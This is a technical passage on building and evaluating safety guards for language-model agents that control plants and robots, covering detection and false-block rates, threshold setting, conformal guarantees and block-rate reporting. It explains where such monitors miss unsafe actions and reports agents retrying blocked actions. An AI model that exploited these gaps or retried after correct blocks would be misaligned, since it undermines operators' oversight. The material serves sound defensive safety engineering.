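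| Combined | | 96.4% | 4.6% | 100% | 462 ms |

For the vote, the model generates five lines of reasoning, and the layer picks the most common action. The robot proceeds normally if agreement is above 80%, acts more cautiously between 50 and 80%, and calls a person below 50%. If four of the five lines of reasoning lead to the same action, agreement is exactly 80%. According to the text, the robot should then act more cautiously, but the printed algorithm lets it proceed normally.

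A more serious gap is that the algorithm checks the action in the original answer against the physical limits, then returns the action that won the vote without checking it. If the original route avoids a worker but the winning route doesn't, the algorithm returns the dangerous route unchecked. Running the physical-limit check on the final action would close the gap and add about 45 ms.

The test set had 500 scenarios, made up of 300 ordinary tasks, 125 edge cases and 75 adversarial ones. Temel also reports results over 1,000 simulated operating hours. Unsafe outputs fell from 18.3% without the guard to 2.4% with it, near misses fell from 47 to 6, and task completion rose from 91.2% to 94.7%.

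### Auditing the combined rates

The 96.4% is a weighted average:

0.15 × 98.7 + 0.28 × 99.8 + 0.42 × 94.2 + 0.15 × 94.0 ≈ 96.4

Each rate covers only the layer's own category of issue. The average would equal the stack's detection rate if each issue belonged to exactly one category and only that category's layer could catch it. Real layers may also catch issues from other categories, so the stack could do better than the average on the same cases, but measuring that would require the layers' joint results.

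The last term is the accuracy of human operators in 50 scenarios. The automatic layers alone contribute 82.3 percentage points. The 96.4% includes the operators' decisions, but the 462 ms covers only the software, including the time to prepare the display, so the two figures describe different systems. The operators took 4.7 seconds on average to respond. Routine tasks go through only the structure and physics layers, so the full stack doesn't check everything the robot does.

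The 4.6% false-positive rate comes from the independence formula:

1 − (1 − 0.012)(1 − 0.003)(1 − 0.031) ≈ 0.046

Whether the checks' false positives are independent matters little here, because the combined false-positive rate would be 3.1% if they all overlapped and 4.6% if none did. A bigger concern is that this rate leaves out the operators' false blocks, although the detection rate includes their correct ones.

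The fall in unsafe outputs from 18.3% to 2.4% is a cut of 87%. If the guard had stopped 96.4% of them, only about 0.7% would have remained. There are several possible explanations:

- The detection rates and the operating-hour results may come from different mixes of tasks.
- An "issue" in the reasoning may not be the same as an unsafe output.
- After a rejection, the model may have produced new reasoning that was also unsafe.
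- Some unsafe actions may have passed because routine tasks skip two layers, or because the winning action was never tested against the limits.

The paper doesn't give enough detail to choose between them. The 87% cut better measures what the guard achieved in the simulation, because it comes from comparing outcomes with and without the whole system.

Temel reports a 94.2% hallucination detection rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.8 to 95.9% and *n* = 500. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives exactly that range for 471 successes in 500 trials, so the calculation evidently uses all 500 scenarios. A detection rate should use only the scenarios that contain a hallucination, and the paper doesn't state how many do. If 94 hallucinations were detected in 100 such scenarios, for example, the interval would be about 88 to 97%.

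If 94.2% is instead the share of all 500 verdicts that were correct, it measures accuracy, not the detection rate. If only 50 of the 500 scenarios contained a hallucination, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time while detecting no hallucinations.

### Ablations that don't add up

An *ablation* removes part of a system and measures what changes. Temel removed each layer in turn and also tested the first three alone.

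| Layer | Unsafe outputs without it | Unsafe outputs with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure | 5.8% | 14.5% |
| 2. Physics | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| 3. Meaning | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| 4. Operator display | 2.4% | Not tested |

Removing the operator display changed nothing, although it accounts for 15% of the issues caught in the main results. Temel explains that the display affects the speed of intervention, not detection. That makes it hard to justify including a 94% detection rate for the display in the combined figure.

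Alone, the other three layers let through 79%, 51% and 61% of the unsafe outputs. Independent filters with those rates would together leave 4.5% of outputs unsafe, but the full stack left only 2.4%. Layers designed for different faults can catch more unsafe outputs together than independent layers would.

But the figures can't all come from simple filters applied to the same proposals. The physics layer alone left 9.3% unsafe, while the physics, structure and display layers together left 12.7%, even though adding filters can't let more unsafe proposals through. The meaning layer prevented 7.1 percentage points of unsafe output on its own, yet removing it from the stack raised unsafe output by 10.3 points. Removing a filter can't let through more unsafe proposals than that filter catches on its own.

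This might be because the model regenerates its answer when one layer rejects it, which changes what the next layer receives. Random differences between runs might also contribute. Either way, the table doesn't show how much each layer adds.

### Testing the assembled stack

A better test starts with a fixed set of proposals and runs every check on every one, even after an earlier check has blocked it. An ordinary log often stops at the first block, which hides what the later checks would have decided. Suppose such a test of 100 bad proposals produced these invented results:

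| Checks that blocked the proposal | Bad proposals |
|---|---|
| Rules, rollout and reviewer | 40 |
| Rules and rollout | 12 |
| Rules and reviewer | 8 |
| Rollout and reviewer | 20 |
| Rules only | 9 |
| Rollout only | 6 |
| Reviewer only | 1 |
| None | 4 |

The rules and the reviewer each catch 69 proposals. But removing the rules would raise misses from 4 to 13, while removing the reviewer would raise them only to 5. The same table for sound proposals would show how many false blocks each removal would prevent.

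Yang found that an extra set of cloud rules cut the rule check's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the extra rules caught none of the bad actions that any group of three judges had missed, so they did not lower the miss rate of those stacks.

The results should also record which verdicts count as a stop. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 bad actions to a person, so its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as stops and 9.8% if they didn't. The results should also record the exact model behind each verdict. In 50 of 112 batches, the service answered with an older Claude Opus model than Yang had requested, often with no sign except the model name stored with the call.

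Tests on fixed proposals don't capture retries or fallbacks, so the stack also needs live or simulated runs with one layer removed at a time. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) added layers one at a time instead, using simulated robots. With the language model alone, 53% of dispatches were false: the robots received commands they shouldn't have. Adding a list of the robots' skills reduced this to 23%. Adding rules to the prompt left it at 23%, and enforcing them in software reduced it to zero.

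Test runs should include faults that could defeat several checks at once, such as a biased sensor or a wrong limit in a shared settings file. An engineer can plant such a fault and count how many checks still work. *Physical Agentic AI* tested eight injected faults, and the enforced version blocked all eight.

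## Setting the blocking threshold

An allow-list gives a yes-or-no answer, but many other checks produce a number, such as a predicted pressure or a probability of fabrication. Someone has to choose the value at which the guard blocks. A stricter threshold reduces missed errors but increases false blocks.

### Limits, margins and scores

Some limits should not be adjusted to make this trade-off. A vessel's pressure rating reflects what the vessel can withstand, so engineers should not raise it to make the guard block fewer sound proposals. The same applies to the 4.0 bar interlock on the simulated reactor. Engineers can, however, choose how close a prediction may come to such a limit, and that margin is also a threshold.

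Suppose a reactor's pressure limit is 4.0 bar, and a rollout predicts its peak pressure with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. With a margin of 0.2 bar, the guard blocks any proposal with a predicted peak above 3.8 bar. When the prediction is exactly 3.8 bar, the true peak exceeds the limit only 2.3% of the time, so nearly all blocks just above the threshold are false. Widening the margin to 0.3 bar cuts the risk at the threshold to 0.13%. But if the predicted peaks of sound proposals are spread evenly between 3.0 and 4.0 bar, it also raises the false-block rate from 20% to 30%.

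Or's warehouse robot shows the same effect. It needs 0.75 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, and the guard adds a 0.2 m margin. When 0.8 m is clear, the guard therefore blocks a move that would have ended 5 cm short of the pallet. On the dusty floor, where stopping takes 0.90 m, the same block prevents a collision.

A margin based on typical errors may be too small for numbers from a language model. Du and Chan describe the model's error only by the probability that it exceeds a given size. They allow for a heavy tail, so very large errors can be far more common than a bell curve predicts.

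### The cost rule

Suppose a detector gives the probability *p* that a proposal is bad. If the guard passes the proposal, the expected loss is p·C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed error. If the guard blocks it, the expected loss is (1 − p)·C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false block. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false block costs $500 and a missed error costs $200,000, the guard should block any proposal whose probability of error is above 500/200,500, or about 0.25%. A proposal that is 99% likely to be sound should therefore be blocked, because its 1% chance of error is above that cut-off.

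The rule can also set a margin. In the reactor example, a 0.25% chance of exceeding 4.0 bar corresponds to a margin of about 0.28 bar. The original margin of 0.2 bar would be right if a missed error did about 43 times as much harm as a false block.

The rule works only if *p* is *calibrated*, meaning that about 1% of the proposals scored at 1% turn out to be bad, and likewise at every other score. If the true risk is ten times the score, a proposal scored at 0.2% would pass, even though the expected loss is $4,000 from running it and $490 from blocking it. Checking calibration at such low scores takes a lot of data. Even if 1,200 proposals with similar scores all proved sound, the true rate of bad ones could still be as high as 0.25%, at 95% confidence.

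Irreversible harm is hard to fit into the rule. If an error could kill someone, any value assigned to that harm is disputable, and as the value grows, the threshold approaches zero and the guard blocks everything. An independent interlock or a cap on the miss rate is better for such cases.

Wrongly blocking a command can also be expensive, as when blocking the command to start the standby reflux pump stops the plant. At the $20,000 per stop that Vyas and Mercangöz assumed, the cut-off for that command would be 9.1% instead of 0.25%. The simple rule also assigns no cost to a correct block, even though the original fault continues afterwards. The costs should therefore include the effects of the fallback, and they will differ between commands.

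### Capping the miss rate first

*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, gives the same cost cut-off but notes that the user has to know the costs and that the rule doesn't keep either error rate below a chosen level. The alternative is the *Neyman-Pearson* approach, which caps the rate of the more serious error and minimises the other. For a guard, the engineer might cap the miss rate at 5% and choose the threshold that gives the fewest false blocks within that cap.

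A threshold that just meets the 5% cap on a sample of bad proposals is about as likely to miss more than 5% of new ones as to miss less. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this way of choosing a threshold on 1,000 simulated datasets. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%.

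Their solution is to hold back some cases of the serious kind and choose a threshold strict enough to allow for chance. If a guard stops all *n* held-back bad proposals, it can claim a miss rate below α with confidence 1 − δ when

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

For a 5% cap and 95% confidence, *n* must be at least 59. With 93 cases the guard may miss one. A 1% cap needs at least 299 cases with no misses. (The paper swaps two of its other examples. A 10% cap with 95% confidence needs 29 cases, not 45.)

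Capping missed events can cause many false alarms when the score separates the two groups poorly. Tong and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 such events among 6,365 records. For their best classifier, they suggest that a 20% cap on missed events might be reasonable if political scientists can accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. Few plants could run with a guard that raised false alarms that often.

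*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) addresses this problem by adding an "undecided" outcome, which lets the method cap both error rates among the cases it decides. A guard could escalate undecided proposals to the operator. The caps don't limit how many proposals are undecided, so a guard could meet both caps and still escalate most proposals.

If a language-model reviewer returns only "pass" or "block", it has no score to adjust, and its instructions serve as the threshold. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for a system prompt that keeps the rate of missed attacks under a certified cap and passes as many harmless requests as possible. The method is for text guards, but a plant could use it for a reviewer of proposals.

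### The base rate

Neither error rate shows how often a block is correct, because that also depends on the *base rate*, the share of proposals that are bad before any guard acts. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-block rate,

share of blocks that are correct = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The table applies this to 100,000 proposals and a guard with 95% detection and 2% false blocks.

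| Bad proposals | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

The guard has the same error rates in every row. If engineers switch to a language model that makes fewer bad proposals, a larger share of the guard's blocks will be wrong. When only 0.1% of proposals are bad, engineers would have to cut the false-block rate from 2% to about 0.1% for half of the blocks to be correct.

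A guard can save money even if only 4.5% of its blocks are correct. At the costs given earlier, the 95 correct blocks avoid $19 million in losses, and the 1,998 false blocks cost about $1 million. But this assumes that people keep taking the blocks seriously when 19 out of 20 are wrong.

### Operators who stop heeding alarms

In laboratory research on alarms, many people respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved true, a pattern psychologists call *probability matching*. An operator who did this with the guard in the bottom row would act on about one block in 20 and would probably ignore most of the 95 correct ones.

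The number of alarms matters as well as their accuracy. In 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. If one operator supervises 20 agents that each make a proposal every five minutes, and the guard wrongly blocks 2% of proposals, the operator would get a false alarm every 12 or 13 minutes. False alarms alone would then use up most of the allowance of one alarm every ten minutes.

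*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which presents a guard for office software agents, argues that guards with only "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts lead users to approve flagged actions without checking them. Its guard can execute an action, ask the user or refuse, so it can refuse a clearly bad action without asking anyone. A plant guard could also block some proposals without calling the operator, so blocking and calling the operator can have different thresholds.

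Engineers can also set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guard for software agents, records the highest risk score in each of a set of safe runs, then sets its thresholds so that only a chosen share of such runs would trigger a false alert. This limits how often false alarms distract operators, but it doesn't limit how many errors the guard misses.

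### Conformal thresholds

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that use held-out cases to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee, even if the scores aren't calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) say in *Robots That Ask For Help* that they were the first to apply it to robots that plan with a language model. In their system, KnowNo, the language model writes several possible next steps, adds the option "none of these", and gives each a probability.

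To set the threshold, the researchers collect *N* scenarios and label the correct step in each. They then compute

κ = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the correct step)

and sort the values of κ from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate ε, the cut-off q is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 scenarios and ε = 15%, that is the 341st value. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

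Suppose q is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to remain. A user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, it picks the plastic bowl without asking.

The correct step is guaranteed to be among the remaining options at least 85% of the time. This rate is an average over new scenarios and possible calibration sets, so it could be lower for a particular set of 400. Ren and colleagues therefore use a slightly stricter cut-off, which gives 99% confidence that the guarantee holds for the set they collected. For a task with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest probability the model gives any correct step in the sequence, because the steps of one task are not independent.

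The guarantee also requires that new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration scenarios, that the person answers correctly, and that the text describes the scene accurately. Even then, it covers the plan and not the robot's movements. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues aimed for a correct plan in 85% of trials. The plan was correct in 87%, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. It asked for help in 67% of trials. In a sorting task, a real robot arm asked for help at least once in 92% of 50 trials.

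A poor score doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the robot ask more often. When the researchers used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the plans still met the target in an evaluation without the robot, but the help rate rose to 86%. Later work has tried to reduce these requests. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer options remain after the cut-off. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) improves the probabilities before calibration. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal sets to the navigation choices of a model that also uses images.

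### What the guarantee covers

A conformal guarantee can sound stronger than it is. *CORA* (2026), a guard for agents that operate phone apps, chooses the loosest threshold for which

(harmful actions passed in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of calibration cases. With 999 cases and a budget of 1%, the threshold may let through nine harmful actions. This caps the share of *all* proposals that are both harmful and executed. It doesn't cap the miss rate. If only 0.1% of proposals are bad, a guard that blocks nothing already meets the 1% budget. To cap the miss rate, engineers have to calibrate on bad proposals alone.

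A single average can also hide a dangerous category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives each type of field in a tool call its own threshold and risk budget, and pools the types that have too few cases. A plant could similarly set a threshold and budget for each type of hazard, with a stricter budget for venting the reactor than for a small temperature change.

A strict cap on the error rate may leave no usable threshold. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested a method on eight sets of text questions, capping the error rate among the answers it gave. With a 5% cap, the method answered questions in only one set, which contained school mathematics problems. It answered no medical exam questions until the cap reached 15%, when it answered 29% of them. Declining to answer is harmless in such a test, but an agent controlling a plant corrects no faults if it never acts.

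*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes R2-VLA, a system that predicts how far the robot's next movement will be from an expert's and requests help when the difference is too large. The researchers calibrate the threshold on whether the robot completes its task, which is closer to what an operator cares about. They try many thresholds on calibration tasks, keep those with strong evidence of few failures, and choose the one that leads to the fewest requests for help.

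The correction for trying many thresholds makes this test strict. Suppose at most 20% of tasks may fail, and there are 200 calibration tasks and 20 candidate thresholds. For 95% confidence overall, a threshold passes only if at most 24 of the 200 tasks fail, or 12%.

In simulation, R2-VLA met its success target in 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task set, and in the other it reached 78.9% against a target of 80%. With the main robot model, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking for help just as often but at random moments gave 65.5%, so the score was useful for choosing when to ask. But the "expert", a separately trained program, made 49% of the decisions, and the success target for the longest tasks was only 40%, a guarantee that would be of little use on a plant.

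### When the plant, model or prompt changes

These guarantees assume that calibration cases and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption can fail when a pump wears, the feedstock changes, someone rewrites the prompt, or the same model is run differently.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice and classification tasks. It changed only the temperature, which controls how spread out a model's probabilities are, and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The prediction sets were meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. On the hardest questions, they contained it 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration, 63.9% on average when the settings differed,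 and 50.8% for the worst mismatch.

The effect varied widely. On a set of phone commands, which is closer to choosing a plant command than an exam is, the average stayed within a few points of the target, but six of the eight models fell below it under their worst mismatch. Calibrating under every expected setting and using the most cautious threshold restored the target in nearly all cases, but left more options in each set. A robot like KnowNo would therefore request help more often.

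An engineer who uses a hosted model may not know when the model or its settings change. In Yang's tests, for example, the service substituted an older model. A guard should therefore log the model version and settings with every score and stop using its threshold when either changes.

Changes in the surroundings are harder to record. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) proposes tracking a measurable condition, such as traffic density, and recalibrating the planner with synthetic data generated for its current value. In a plant, the condition might be cooling-water temperature. This method helps only with changes in conditions that the plant measures.

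### From labelled cases to live control

To set a threshold, engineers should start with labelled proposals, group them by hazard and record the plant state with each one. Proposals from the same fault episode resemble each other, so engineers should put the whole episode in either the calibration set or the test set. Otherwise, they will be testing the threshold partly on proposals that closely resemble those used to fit it.

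They then choose the thresholds on the calibration set, fix them, and measure both error rates on the test set. If the results are poor and they adjust a threshold, they need new test cases, because the old ones have influenced the choice.

The next step is to run the whole system on live plant data without sending commands to the controller. The model makes proposals, and the guard logs which ones it would block. At one proposal every five minutes, two weeks would produce about 4,000 proposals and, with a 2% false-block rate, about 80 false blocks, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of that rate. The miss rate takes much longer to measure. If 0.1% of proposals are bad, collecting the 59 bad cases needed for a 5% cap on the miss rate would take nearly seven months. Engineers will therefore need to add planted or simulated faults, which may not resemble the real ones.

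This kind of trial also can't show what a proposal would have done, because nothing carries it out. People or simulations have to judge each proposal, and the plant never responds to the agent's earlier actions. Release should therefore happen in stages. The agent might first advise an operator, then make small, reversible changes with approval, and later make the same changes alone. Each stage needs a condition for moving to the next and a trigger for going back, such as a missed error or a surge in blocked actions.

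Engineers should repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompt, sensors, equipment or limits, before restoring the agent's authority. Liu and colleagues recalibrate with fresh tasks whenever their robot adds new examples to its memory, and they divide the permitted chance of a wrong guarantee among the rounds. If the total is 5% and there are ten rounds, each round gets 0.5%. Under the Neyman-Pearson formula, capping the miss rate at 5% would then require 104 bad cases per round, with none missed, instead of 59. Frequent model updates therefore require considerably more testing to keep the guard calibrated.

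## Measuring and reporting block rates

The block rate is the easiest figure to get from a live trial, because the guard's log already contains the number of proposals and the number of blocks. It combines three quantities:

block rate = b·d + (1 − b)·f

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-block rate. The term b·d covers the bad proposals that the guard stops, and (1 − b)·f covers the sound ones. The log gives only their sum, and many combinations of *b*, *d* and *f* fit it equally well.

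### Two guards with one block rate

Suppose engineers run two guards on the same 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, blocked | 95 | 50 |
| Bad, passed | 5 | 50 |
| Sound, blocked | 198 | 243 |
| Sound, passed | 9,702 | 9,657 |
| Block rate | 2.93% | 2.93% |

Both guards block 293 proposals, but Guard A misses 5 bad proposals, compared with 50 for Guard B, and makes fewer false blocks.

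When bad proposals are rare, a guard's block rate depends little on how many of them it catches. If Guard A stopped catching bad proposals, its block rate would fall only from 2.93% to 1.98%, and someone watching a chart of daily blocks might mistake the drop for an improvement.

A rise in the block rate is just as ambiguous. Guard A's block rate would reach about 3.9% if either the share of bad proposals doubled to 2% or the false-block rate rose from 2% to 3%. A better language model would fix the first problem, but the second would require a better guard.

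### What a field log leaves out

A field log gives the totals, 293 blocks and 9,707 passes, but doesn't show which proposals were sound. When a guard blocks a change to 356 K, the column never receives the command, so nobody sees what the change would have done. If the plant then runs normally, the block may have prevented a trip or stopped a harmless adjustment. If the plant trips, the original fault may have caused it, or the blocked change may have been the correction the plant needed.

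Missed errors are also hard to see, because a plant can often tolerate a bad command when a controller compensates, an interlock acts or the fault ends before it does damage. If only one missed error in ten set off an alarm, Guard B's 50 misses would produce about five alarms, and Guard A's five would usually produce one or none.

If engineers investigate every block but only the passes that led to an alarm, they will overestimate the guard's detection rate. For Guard B, they would find the 50 correct blocks and about five of the misses, and calculate a detection rate of 50/55, or 91%, when the true rate is 50%. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when patients who test positive get a follow-up examination and most of the others don't.

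When operators override a block and send the command anyway, the result shows what the command does. But operators override the blocks that look wrong to them, so these results don't represent blocks in general.

### Reviewing random samples

Experts can fill in the missing labels by reviewing past proposals. They could review all 293 blocks but would need a random sample of the 9,707 passes.

Suppose they review 300 of Guard A's passes and find no errors. By the Neyman-Pearson formula given earlier, the error rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or roughly 97 misses among the 9,707 passes. When *n* reviewed cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

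That bound is loose for a guard. If there were 97 misses alongside the 95 correct blocks, the detection rate would be only 49%. A sample of 300 passes from Guard B, which has 50 misses among its passes, would contain no misses about 21% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 sampled passes with no misses, but a sample of that size would probably include at least one of Guard A's five misses.

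Reviewers can use their time better by checking more of the risky passes, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose 500 passes scored just below the blocking threshold, and reviewers check 250 of these and 50 of the other 9,207. Each borderline case they check then represents two passes, and each of the others represents about 184. If they find two misses near the threshold and one elsewhere, the estimate is 2·2 + 1·184 = 188 misses. Treating the 300 cases as one simple sample would give 97. A single case contributes 184 of the 188 estimated misses, so this design measures confident errors poorly, although it is good at finding borderline ones.

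Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the bad proposals they see, a clean sample of 300 allows about 121 misses instead of 97. They may also tend to agree with the guard's decision if they know it, or to call a proposal bad because the plant later tripped. They should therefore see only the proposal and the data available when it was made.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control simulated robots, used a blind check of this kind on its automatic judge. The author labelled a random 50 of the 12,658 judged answers without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. With a sample this small, the author and the judge could agree on all 50 answers and still disagree on nearly 6% of the full set, or about 740 answers. Blinding can also fail by accident. Joo and Kim, who used language models to score diagnoses of the dry-room plant, replaced one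 of these judges after discovering that it had had access to their notes.

Blinding also doesn't help if the reviewers rely on the same faulty sensor reading as the guard.

### Replaying past proposals

Engineers can run several guards on the same recorded proposals and compare their verdicts. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* for agents that manage databases and computing infrastructure. They studied what a guard should do when something changes after the agent reads the state but before it acts. For example, just before an agent publishes a data snapshot, someone may add an audit note, which is harmless, or the snapshot may fail validation, in which case publishing it would be wrong.

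They compared three rules:

| Guard blocks if | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% of 1,600 | 0 of 3,520 |
| The record concerned has changed | 80% of 1,600 | 0 of 3,520 |
| A condition for the action no longer holds | 0% of 1,600 | 0 of 3,520 |

None of the three guards allowed an unsafe write in these tests, but the share of safe commands they blocked ranged from none to all. Readings in a plant change constantly, so a guard that blocked commands after any change would let almost none through. A rule that checked only the condenser's cooling-water flow before allowing more steam would avoid most of those blocks.

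The researchers could tell whether each verdict was right because their test system carried out the writes and a separate program checked the effects. A field log has no such results for blocked actions, so replaying the log through two guards can show where they disagree but not which one is right.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, use records of past runs to test new rules before an agent has to obey them. All four of their test environments are simulated and text-based, covering household tasks, science experiments, crafting and online shopping. A language model studies failed and successful runs and fills in a rule from a fixed menu, such as "select the thermometer before the object to be measured". Ordinary software turns the rule into a guard and runs it over the recorded actions. It then calculates

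cov = failed runs with at least one blocked action / all failed runs

eff = effective actions that the rule blocks / all effective actions

An action is *effective* if it changed what the agent observed. The software counts these actions in successful runs and in failed runs that got far enough to be useful. It accepts a rule if cov is at least 0.3, eff is at most 0.15, and the rule blocks at most 10% of the actions in successful runs.

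The eff score predicted which rules would do harm on held-out runs with an AUROC of 0.966, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful rule scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 96.6% of the time. The AUROC measures how well the score ranks whole rules, not how often a guard judges an action correctly. Rules that passed the replay test blocked useful actions at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 23.1% for rejected rules.

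When Zhao and colleagues removed the replay test, coverage (cov) rose from 21.1% to 43.3%. Harmful blocking rose from zero to 6.9%, and the agent's average task score fell from 50.8 to 48.4. The extra rules therefore caught more failed runs, but partly by blocking correct actions. The zero here, the 6.5% above and the paper's 18.8% for accepted rules come from different analyses, so none is a general false-block rate.

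Successful runs were essential evidence for writing rules. In an early shopping test, the language model was shown only failed runs, and the rule it proposed wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful ones. A plant that wrote its rules only from incident reports could make the same mistake.

Applying this method to equipment would require a different definition of a useful action, because a change in the readings doesn't show that an action was right. Opening a drain valve by mistake changes the readings too, and the right action may be to check a pressure or hold a setpoint, which may change nothing. Replaying a recorded run also can't show what would happen after a new block. If a rule would have stopped the third command, the model might have chosen a different fourth command, which the record doesn't contain.

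### Simulated and planted cases

A simulator can carry out a blocked proposal without risk to show what would have happened. In the *SayDo* tests, hand-written conditions for each task check whether the simulated world ever passed through an unsafe state, whether the robot finished the task and whether it told the operator. These automatic labels make it practical to score thousands of proposals, but they count only the harms that someone wrote a condition for. Errors in the plant model also distort the labels, and if the guard uses the same model for its rollouts, it will share those errors.

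Engineers can also plant known errors, such as a proposal that cites an invented temperature of 347 K, and count how many the guard stops. They should run these tests on a copy of the guard that is not connected to the controller.

Planted cases test only for errors that people think to plant. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their rules didn't cover, such as a worker quota running out just before the agent uses it. The guard that checked only the declared conditions had a perfect score on the hazards its rules covered, but it missed each of these five in all 20 trials. The two stricter guards stopped three of the five, so some of the changes they readily blocked were real dangers that nobody had listed.

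Block rates measured on small planted sets also have wide confidence bounds. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tests language models on a two-armed robot, with 20 trials of each task. Four of the tasks are unsafe instructions that the model should refuse. A model that refused one of these instructions in all 20 trials could still carry it out up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

The mix of planted cases matters as much as their number. Suppose a guard catches every easy error and 60% of hard ones. It catches 80% of the errors in a test set with equal numbers of each, but 96% in a facility where nine errors in ten are easy. If the estimated miss rate is 5% from planted cases but 50% from a random sample of passes, the planted cases were probably too easy.

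### Choosing what to divide by

The safety layer refused 25 of 61 commands on the dry-room plant, which gives the 41% block rate. The software rejected two further commands before they reached the safety layer, because they named setpoints that the plant doesn't open for writing. Including them gives 27 of 63, or 43%. Of the original 61 commands, 15 were refused because the run didn't permit their setpoints, which the agent could discover only by trying. Leaving those out gives 10 of 46, or 22%. All three figures are correct, but none is an error rate, because the results don't classify the commands as sound or bad.

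A false-block rate also depends on its denominator. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the guard that blocked after any change to a record stopped 1,280 harmless actions, which is 80% of the 1,600 harmless cases but 36% of all 3,520 decisions. The false-block rate as defined here is 80%.

Counting runs instead of individual proposed actions can make a guard look much worse or much better. *DreamGuard* treats each run as one case, so a single intervention makes a safe run a false positive. If a guard wrongly blocks 2% of sound actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 33% of safe runs that are 20 actions long. Under the same rule, an unsafe run counts as caught if the guard intervenes at any step, even a harmless one. False alarms alone could therefore make the guard appear to catch a third of unsafe runs.

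An intervention may also come too late. One suggested measure is a separate rate that counts a bad proposal as stopped only if the guard decides before the machine is committed to the action. If the guard blocks a proposal when a robot can no longer brake in time to avoid a pallet, the block rate counts that block, but this separate rate does not.

Per-action violation rates can also mislead when runs differ in length. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, an agent without rules often ended its run early with a fatal mistake and took only 220 actions in 20 runs. With rules, the runs lasted longer and contained 625 actions. Ten violations would be 4.5% of the smaller total but 1.6% of the larger one. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of runs with a violation as their main measure for that environment.

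Retries inflate the count of blocked actions by an amount that depends on the guard's messages. Zheng and colleagues tested what models did after a correct block, when any repeat of the action would be unsafe. The models tried again after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the record's version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of its contents. They tried again after 1.6% when the message gave the failed condition and its current value. If a log counted every attempt, the guard with the vague message would appear to block nearly 50% more actions, even though its rules were no different. Reports are clearer when they list first attempts separately and then state how each request ended.

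A report should also state how it classifies modified commands. The robot guard in *Inspect Robots* changes any value outside the operating limits to the nearest permitted one, and Temel's published algorithm for a warehouse robot labels a more cautious version of an action "pass". If 150 of Guard A's 293 interventions were modifications, its block rate would be 2.93% with them and 1.43% without. A modified command can still be unsafe. To measure this, Or suggests calculating how far the final commands exceed their limits, averaged over all proposals and limits. That average can hide a serious case. Among 10,000 proposals with ten limits each, one command 50% over its limit adds only 0.000005, so the report should also give the largest excess.

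Test sets usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than a plant would produce. *NEXUS* (2026), a guard for software agents, caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans in a synthetic test and wrongly flagged 1 of 25 safe ones, so it flagged 77% of the test set. With the same error rates and only 1% of plans unsafe, it would flag about 4.9%. The false-block rate is also uncertain, because one error in 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 20%. Among 9,900 safe plans, that could mean anywhere from about 70 to more than 1,900 false blocks.

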